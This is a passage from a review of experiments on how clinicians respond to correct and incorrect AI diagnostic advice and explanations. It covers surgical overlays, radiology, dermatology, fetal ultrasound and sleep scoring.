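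*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports similar numbers for endoscopists making diagnoses in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The examiners were right in about 74% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. These figures imply that the AI was right about 85% of the time, so the examiners would have done better by always agreeing with it. The figures also imply that the examiners caught roughly 36% of the AI's errors and rejected 19% of its correct suggestions.

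Some errors in surgery do more harm than others, however, which changes the answer considerably. Suppose an overlay is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 overlays, the surgeons in the experiment would catch about 4 of the 10 wrong ones and reject about 21 of the 90 correct ones. Review is then worthwhile if accepting one wrong overlay does more harm than about five needless rejections. If the model is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to about eleven. If a needless rejection adds a minute of dissection and a wrong acceptance can lead to the loss of a bile duct, review could easily be worthwhile at either accuracy. It would be harder to justify for a loan officer, whose two kinds of mistake are closer in cost.

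The calculation also assumes that a surgeon who rejects a wrong overlay then does the right thing, which is optimistic. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. They rejected the recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. In the other 71, they had sometimes rejected a correct recommendation, and sometimes they and the AI may both have been wrong. Junior residents were right in only 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected the recommendation, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 11 of 26 for professors.

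### What a still frame leaves out

During an operation, a surgeon can move the camera, pull the tissue aside and look again from another angle. A few seconds of careful dissection may reveal that the overlay was wrong. Surgeons might therefore catch more errors in the operating theatre than they did in the experiment, where they saw only still frames. But they might also catch fewer, because they would be operating at the same time and nobody would have asked them to judge the overlay. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

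Accepting a wrong overlay also doesn't prove that the overlay caused the mistake, because the surgeon might have cut in the same place without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* separates these possibilities by comparing consultations in which doctors saw the software's suggested diagnosis with others in which it was generated but hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was displayed and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. On these figures, much of what looks like obedience to the AI is doctors independently making the same mistake as the software.

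Surgeons may well share errors with an overlay in this way, since some have trouble finding the landmarks on their own and so have little basis for checking the overlay. The trainees in the Keio University pilot had five or six years of experience after graduating, and half of them had done more than about 60 gallbladder removals. Sonoda and colleagues found that without the overlay, these trainees correctly identified the area calling for caution only 64% of the time and the gallbladder's surface 62% of the time.

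### Experience helps, but not enough

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known test of how specialists respond to wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
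|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience mattered only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right. A hospital that judged its staff by how well they worked with a model that was usually right would not learn which of them could catch its errors.

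Even doctors trained to evaluate an AI's answers can still be misled by wrong ones. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. Each doctor then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Doctors whose AI gave only accurate suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who had errors planted in three of the suggestions averaged 73.3%. In one planted error, the AI proposed the wrong nerve disease and cited a muscle test that the doctors had not been given. Because all the doctors took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

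Bihorac also describes a larger American experiment that found a gap of almost the same size. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model than when they worked unaided.

Surgeons also tend to judge written reasoning too generously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* summarises a study in which Leon and colleagues asked surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw reference answers from experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from approval to disapproval and only 2.59% the other way. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, 10.16% of ratings went from approval to disapproval. Most ratings did not change,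 but when the surgeons misjudged an answer, they had usually approved one they should have rejected. In an operating theatre, they would have no reference answer to correct them.

An expert can spot a wrong recommendation and follow it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images, asking them to classify each image on a standard scale of suspicion and choose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow that estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong classification with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Testing only whether experts notice errors would therefore miss some of their wrong decisions.

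### When outcomes contradict the model

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experts discover a model's errors from what happens to their patients. Its two experiments included a total of 223 people who said they were doctors, recruited through an online survey platform.

Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for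 each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Working drug: "highly sensitive" | Working drug: "less sensitive" | Useless drug: "highly sensitive" | Useless drug: "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors believed the labels throughout, so they withheld the working drug from nearly half of the patients in one group. They also wrongly concluded that the useless drug worked.

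The second mistake is easier to understand than the first. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to leave some patients untreated and compare. In the first experiment, the doctors left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to learn much from. But they could check the labels without leaving anyone untreated. They gave the working drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Both groups recovered at about the same rate, but the doctors did not use this evidence.

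Doctors' opinions of the AI's reliability and their general attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, although Vinas and colleagues measured this only in the first experiment. This is another case in which trust, as measured by a questionnaire, is a poor predictor of reliance.

These experiments support only limited conclusions. The disease was invented, so the doctors could not check the labels against their medical knowledge. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Deferring to the label was perhaps sensible at first, but still believing it after 60 patients is harder to defend. An earlier version found the same pattern among members of the public, with labels that were not described as coming from an AI. The weakness may therefore lie in how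 people learn from labels in general, and medical training does not seem to remove it.

### Ignoring good advice

Experts who watch only for over-reliance can still make many mistakes by rejecting correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants from 10 countries looked for bleeding in head scans. Each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction plus marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice reduced their accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did, and they rejected it most when uncertain.

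The study appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. According to a summary by the physician Yusuf Yeşil, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other doctors and trainees, and the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with marks on the scan raised the odds of a right answer by 84% compared with no AI. This would take someone from being right 80% of the time to about 88%. The marks helped most with difficult bleeds but did not make reading significantly faster.

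This result is compatible with the surgical overlay experiment, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two kinds of mistake don't have equal chances to occur. When 80% of the advice is right, readers have four times as many opportunities to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. At the surgeons' acceptance rates, 100 overlays, 80 of them correct, would lead to about 18 needless rejections and 12 wrong acceptances. Under-reliance would cause more of the errors even though the surgeons were far worse at handling wrong overlays than correct ones. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will come from experts who overrule them.

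The pattern also appears beyond brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice, and it reduced accuracy more.

False alarms are one likely reason doctors ignore good advice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists thought their tool's false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. An AI also can't correct a radiologist's mistakes if the radiologist trusts it only when it agrees with them. Half of those surveyed said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and just two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

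Another reason is that radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own badly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper in which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared radiologists with an ideal reader who gives every piece of information its proper weight. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although the same faint shadow can mislead both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

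Doctors can also abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's output, and in 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. Such changes were rare compared with the 384 errors that the clinicians corrected.

Distrust of machines seems to explain little of this. A randomised study of internal medicine faculty, described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), found that doctors rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists and adopted it at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. In an X-ray experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the stated source of the advice made only a marginal difference to how doctors rated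 its quality. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it supposedly came from an AI or a radiologist. Hospitals therefore probably can't rely on an "AI-generated" label to make doctors careful.

### Judging first

If seeing a recommendation makes it harder to think independently, the obvious remedy is to have the expert decide first. A radiologist who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's and easily see any disagreement. W. Michael Brode, in a review that Bihorac cites, recommends that doctors form their own assessment first and that developers build this step into their software. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that, in dermatology, people relied on the AI more when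 they saw explanations before forming their own view.

Direct tests on doctors have been less encouraging about forming a judgement before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI each assessed written cases, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy, even though an independent judgement should help when the AI is unreliable.

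One explanation is that people can still give up a correct first answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study of breast images in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. The same radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own reading in one session and after it in another, at least a month apart. When they saw the AI's rating first, they sometimes followed a wrong one. Judging first protects against that error, but the radiologists still sometimes changed a correct decision to match a wrong rating they saw afterward.

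Judging before seeing the advice may also make experts stubborn. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* all judged first, and their main error was ignoring correct advice. But the clinicians in the ear study also judged first, and they accepted 79% of the recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis. When those contradicting recommendations were wrong, the clinicians rejected at least two thirds of them. They did considerably better than the surgeons did with wrong overlays, but the tasks are so different that judging first may have had nothing to do with it.

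When the clinician goes first, the AI's answer can also be less independent. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's answer contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given the clinician's list first, but in only 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and gets it back may take this for confirmation. Bihorac suggests that the doctor and the AI should each record an impression before either is shown the other's, which would remove the problem with almost no extra effort.

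A surgeon can't write down a judgement before every cut, but could find the landmarks before asking for the model's overlay. This would work best at a few points where the operation pauses anyway, such as just before dividing the cystic duct.

### Giving a reason

Another procedure is to make experts state a reason for their decision. They then have to look for evidence, and may notice that there is none beyond the model's output. The residents who classified breast images correctly but then followed the wrong estimate might have reconsidered if they had needed to write down why that classification called for that treatment.

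If only people who override the model have to give reasons, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Such a rule would reduce careless overrides but increase careless acceptance. The loan officers in Zhejiang have to record reasons for their decisions in general, which avoids this bias, though an officer can still decide first and write the reasons afterwards.

The closest test measured learning among medical students in China, none of whom had to catch a wrong recommendation. One AI gave them answers on request, while another asked them to explain their reasoning and never gave an answer. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Bihorac reports that 24.6% of those who had started with only the questioning AI got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The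 analysis covered 389 of the 496 students in the trial. Explaining their reasoning seems to have made the students better diagnosticians, but practising surgeons may have less to gain.

### A second reader

A second reader helps when the two readers make different mistakes, as radiologists and AI apparently do when they look for bleeding in the brain. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study at several hospitals, the AI detected all 12 bleeds that radiologists missed and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed, so together they could in principle have caught every one.

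When the AI and the radiologists disagree, someone has to decide which to believe. The AI raised a false alarm on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. If the radiologists saw the AI's alerts, as the study's title suggests, they missed those 12 bleeds despite correct warnings. The AI's warnings are of little use to a radiologist who has learned from false alarms to dismiss them.

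Suppose two surgeons judge overlays independently, each with the acceptance rates from the still-frame experiment. If either can veto an overlay, together they stop 63% of the wrong ones but also 41% of the correct ones. Their review then beats always following the model only if the model is right less than 61% of the time, compared with 63% for a single surgeon. If they reject an overlay only when both object, they stop just 16% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, but the break-even accuracy rises to 74%. Requiring both to object gives more right answers when the model is good. Letting either one veto is better when a missed error is far worse than a delay, as it is before a surgeon cuts a duct.

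These figures overstate how much the second surgeon helps, because two people looking at the same picture with the same overlay will often make the same mistake. A colleague who looked at the picture without the overlay would be a better check.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and the mammography experiment, in which inexperienced readers were the most easily misled. An AI second reader is therefore both most useful and most dangerous when a trainee is left alone with it at night.

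### Evidence from live surgery

Surgeons have used overlays in real operations, but no trial has yet shown how often surgeons notice when an overlay is wrong. The trial at two Toronto hospitals, described in University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, may provide the first randomised evidence on whether an overlay makes gallbladder surgery safer. In early 2026, its registry entry listed it as still enrolling, with no results.

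The plan is for 10 surgeons to perform five operations each. Half of the surgeons will use two AI models, and the other half will operate as usual. Expert reviewers who don't know which group a recording comes from will judge whether the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety, which means clearing away enough tissue to see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder before cutting either. They will also measure how much of the dissection stayed above the line marking the area considered safe.

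Fifty operations are far too few to show a change in bile duct injuries, because at the usual rate of major injury, the most likely number among 50 patients is zero, with or without AI. The critical view is a reasonable substitute measure because it is meant to prevent the misidentification that causes most injuries. The bigger problem is that the trial randomises surgeons, with only five in each group, so one unusually careful surgeon would account for a fifth of a group's operations.

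Even a clearly positive result would not show how surgeons respond to a wrong overlay. A research coordinator will take notes during each operation, but none of the planned outcomes measures how often the overlay is wrong or what surgeons do when it is. Reviewers could learn this from the recordings if they also marked each moment when the overlay was wrong and checked where the surgeon cut next.

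## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians usually become more accurate when they see a model's prediction. Adding an explanation tends to bring a small further gain, or none that researchers can distinguish from chance, though it often makes clinicians more confident in their answers. Clinicians often ask for explanations, and developers provide them partly in the hope that seeing the reasons for a model's answer will help doctors notice when it is wrong, but experiments so far have found little evidence of this.

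### From trust to decisions

Early studies mostly tested whether explanations made clinicians trust a model. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed the ten such studies found in a March 2023 search. Explanations increased trust in five of them and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation, and complicated or incoherent ones could reduce trust. The evidence was weak, since every study had at least a moderate risk of bias and one had only two participants.

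One of the ten studies also looked at how clinicians handled wrong advice. Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 doctors and pharmacists working with recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation when it came with an explanation, but explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. Some of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions, but these did not protect them from the model's errors.

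Later experiments have not overturned that result, but they suggest that an explanation's effect depends on its form and on who reads it. They compared several kinds of explanation, often analyzing right and wrong advice separately.

### Four kinds of support for a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on doctors and on the public. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia University's DBMI. The detailed figures come from the December 2025 preprint.

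The 623 members of the public decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses, most likely first, for photographs of many skin conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma. A separate group of 320 medical students did the physicians' task. Everyone saw 12 images, half of them of dark skin. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images shown to the public and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 shown to the physicians.

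The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw only the AI's prediction and a confidence figure. Each of the other three also saw a different kind of explanation: a heat map of the regions that most affected the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale.

A separate model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain that diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, participants therefore read an argument for the wrong answer.

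With the AI's help, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of support.

| Support | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of support that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. The written rationale did better overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the rationale would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

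The overall gain also looks less impressive for a cancer test because it came mostly from fewer false alarms. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Half the images showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

Poor explanations could still persuade people. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation, and when the AI was right, people did better with a low-quality written rationale than with a low-quality heat map or set of similar images. The rationales rarely included invented features but often included ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which sounds like a good reason to suspect cancer to someone without medical training.

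### What the physicians gained

Working alone, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of the images and included it among their three diagnoses for 16.1%. With the AI, the first figure rose 21.5 points to about 33%, and the second rose 43.5 points to about 60%. First-choice accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when physicians saw only the prediction, and least, by 17.7 points, when they saw a written rationale.

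The preprint supports only the conclusion that no explanation clearly improved on the bare prediction. The bare prediction's 8.1-point advantage over the rationale was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in the prediction's favour to 4.4 points in the rationale's. An average of only about 38 physicians saw each kind of support, too few to rank them reliably. Press accounts nonetheless treat this ranking as a finding. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction".

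The physicians could have gained much more than they did, since copying every AI prediction would have made them right on about 79% of the images instead of 33%. They listed the correct diagnosis second or third in about 27% of cases, which suggests that many kept their own first choice and added the AI's below it. This might be reasonable in a clinic, where a doctor can test for all three diagnoses.

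### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. They suggest that physicians use an explanation to check an existing hypothesis, while lay people use it to form a belief.

However, the physicians had almost no accuracy to lose. If a physician mistook a Lyme rash for ringworm and then switched to the AI's wrong suggestion of eczema, the score would stay the same because both diagnoses are wrong. Even if the physicians had followed the AI every time, their accuracy on the images it got wrong could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, assuming those images were as hard as the rest. The public started at about 70% accuracy and had only two options, so every switch to a wrong prediction replaced a correct answer.

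The study's other measure has a similar weakness. The researchers called participants deferential if all their correct final answers were on images where the AI was correct. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. At an accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting all of those images wrong and so being classed as deferential. For a member of the public, the chance would be about 9%.

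The measure therefore partly reflects a lack of skill, and would be linked to low skill even if nobody followed the AI. This weakens another of the study's findings, that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own. Xu and colleagues take that finding as a sign that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead, which may well be true.

The medical students provide better evidence because they worked on the same task as the physicians. After statistical adjustment, the share who counted as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and Xu and colleagues report that written rationales misled the students more easily. Lower skill could again explain part of the gap. Some of the physicians' resilience is probably real, but to measure it, researchers would need to count how often a physician's final diagnosis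 matched the AI's wrong one.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Some participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's advice. Others saw the advice immediately, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy for either the public or the physicians.

However, more people counted as deferential when the advice came first. Among the public, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. Among the physicians, the increase was largest, at 19 points, for those who read written rationales. Columbia DBMI describes this as a vulnerability for the physicians, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

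Because the researchers assigned the order at random, differences in skill should matter less in this comparison. But the groups are very small. Dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of support and order leaves about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points is about four people. Judging first is still an easy precaution, but this experiment adds little to the mixed evidence for it.

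### Some clinicians do worse

An average can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor in Britain to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images, so that a sonographer could see, in effect, that the fetus resembled one known to be at, for example, 30 weeks.

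The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates (p = 0.008). With explanations it fell further to 14.3, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The explanations always came last, so practice might account for some of this small improvement. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it. They may have had little basis for overruling it, since sonographers normally take measurements instead of estimating age by eye.

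Some participants became less accurate when they saw the explanations. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more (correlation 0.74). If this held up in a larger group, a hospital could let staff try explanations and switch them off for those who found them unhelpful. But Nicolson and colleagues note that an earlier study of prescribing found no link between how useful doctors found explanations and how much the explanations influenced them.

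Explanations can improve specialists' average accuracy without helping every specialist. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) describes a study of 76 dermatologists who distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of image, was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these individual changes must be due to chance, because nobody performs identically twice. The average gain is some of the best evidence that a well-designed explanation can make experts more accurate.

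### Reasoning laid out in steps

The format of a language model's explanation is easy to change. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in a randomly assigned format.

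The standard format gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential format listed five diagnoses, most likely first, with a brief justification for each. The step-by-step format, known as chain of thought, gave one diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
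|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns show ranges because the researchers separated cases with sound explanations from cases with faulty ones. Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant improvement over working without AI. Radiologists who saw it also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the standard format (p = 0.040).

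However, the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning changed its answers as well as its explanations. One patient had masses in the liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The differential list began with metastatic carcinoma and omitted melanoma, the correct diagnosis. The step-by-step answer linked the long blindness to a tumour that had started in the eye, and gave melanoma as the diagnosis. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step version may have benefited from the better answer rather than from the reasoning.

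When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. Radiologists scored 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the differential list and 89.6% with the standard format. The second analysis is easier to interpret, but it leaves out the cases where the formats gave different answers, and reasoning may have mattered most in those cases.

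The paper attributes the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge the AI's output, but the figures on wrong advice don't fit this explanation well. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw detailed reasoning as when they saw almost none. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They seem to have judged the diagnosis itself and paid less attention to the steps. This evidence is limited, though, because only four of the 20 step-by-step answers gave a wrong diagnosis.

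The differential list is perhaps the more worrying format because doctors already think in such lists. In seven cases the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, and radiologists mostly followed it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop considering others. This might explain the errors when the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but in three of the seven cases it was further down. Radiologists may have taken the order of the list as a judgement they had no reason to dispute.

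### Explanations as a second look

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with eight professional sleep scorers. As in their regular work, they marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. An AI suggested where arousals began. Sometimes the scorers saw only these suggestions, and sometimes they also saw the AI's confidence at each moment and the signals that had most influenced it. The suggestions appeared either from the start or after the scorers had marked the recording alone.

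The main result was that explanations improved scorers' performance relative to the AI's by about 30% when the AI's suggestions came after manual scoring. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding real arousals without marking false ones, and divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's. The AI's own performance varied, so the 30% does not measure the change in the scorers' F1 alone.

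The scorers averaged 0.52 without explanations and 0.59 with them, a gain of about 13%. The ratio of their average to the AI's score rose by 30%, from 0.69 to about 0.90, partly because the AI scored 0.66 on the recording paired with explanations, compared with 0.75 on the other. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so even the 13% gain might reflect a night that was easier to score.

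How much the AI helped also depended on whose labels were used to define an arousal. The 30% figure uses labels from the clinic whose data trained the AI. Against those labels, the scorers' average F1 rose from 0.42 when they worked alone to 0.56 after they saw the AI's suggestions, with or without explanations. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the marks that the scorers and the clinic's expert had made without AI. Against this consensus, the scorers' average F1 was 0.57 both before and after the AI's help. They found 84% of the consensus arousals with the AI, up from 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%.

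The consensus somewhat favours unaided scorers, because it includes their unaided marks. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. So the AI's help may have been useful, but there is no firm evidence that it made the scoring more accurate.

The scorers added more of the AI's suggestions when they saw explanations, and half of them deleted none of their own marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that scorers could not reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, as judged by the consensus. One scorer who had suggestions without explanations from the start checked only the parts of the recording that the AI had marked. Even so, seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the version with explanations with minor changes or none.

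### What explanations change

The table sorts these experiments by outcome. Each entry gives the apparent effect of adding an explanation to a prediction, and a dash means there is no comparable result.

| Experiment | Acceptance | Confidence | Accuracy | Detection of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, public, written rationale | Higher | Less in line with accuracy when the AI was wrong | No clear change | Worse |
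| Xu and colleagues, physicians, written rationale | — | Slightly higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nicolson and colleagues | No clear change | Slightly higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | — | — | Higher | — |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step by step | Slightly higher for right advice | — | Higher, but not on matched cases | No better |
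| Kraft and colleagues | Higher | — | Higher by the clinic's labels | No better |

Acceptance rose most clearly among the public and the sleep scorers. Among the sonographers, agreement with the model rose from 70% to 73%, and the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the model's estimate, rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Neither change was statistically significant. Both averages were already fairly high before the explanations appeared, and they include participants who moved in opposite directions.

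Confidence rises more consistently, but the increases can be tiny. When the sonographers saw explanations, their confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust did not increase. Their average agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although this could be chance, and they ended the study less willing to use such software in their own practice. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match the way the sonographers judged the images. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) became more confident and more trusting, and that system's explanations closely matched dermatologists' own.

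Confidence is more useful when people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Among the primary care physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written rationales, compared with 0.08 without AI. The rationales did not make the physicians more accurate, but the higher correlation still counts in their favour, because a physician who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Among the public, written rationales made people surer of wrong answers when the AI was wrong.

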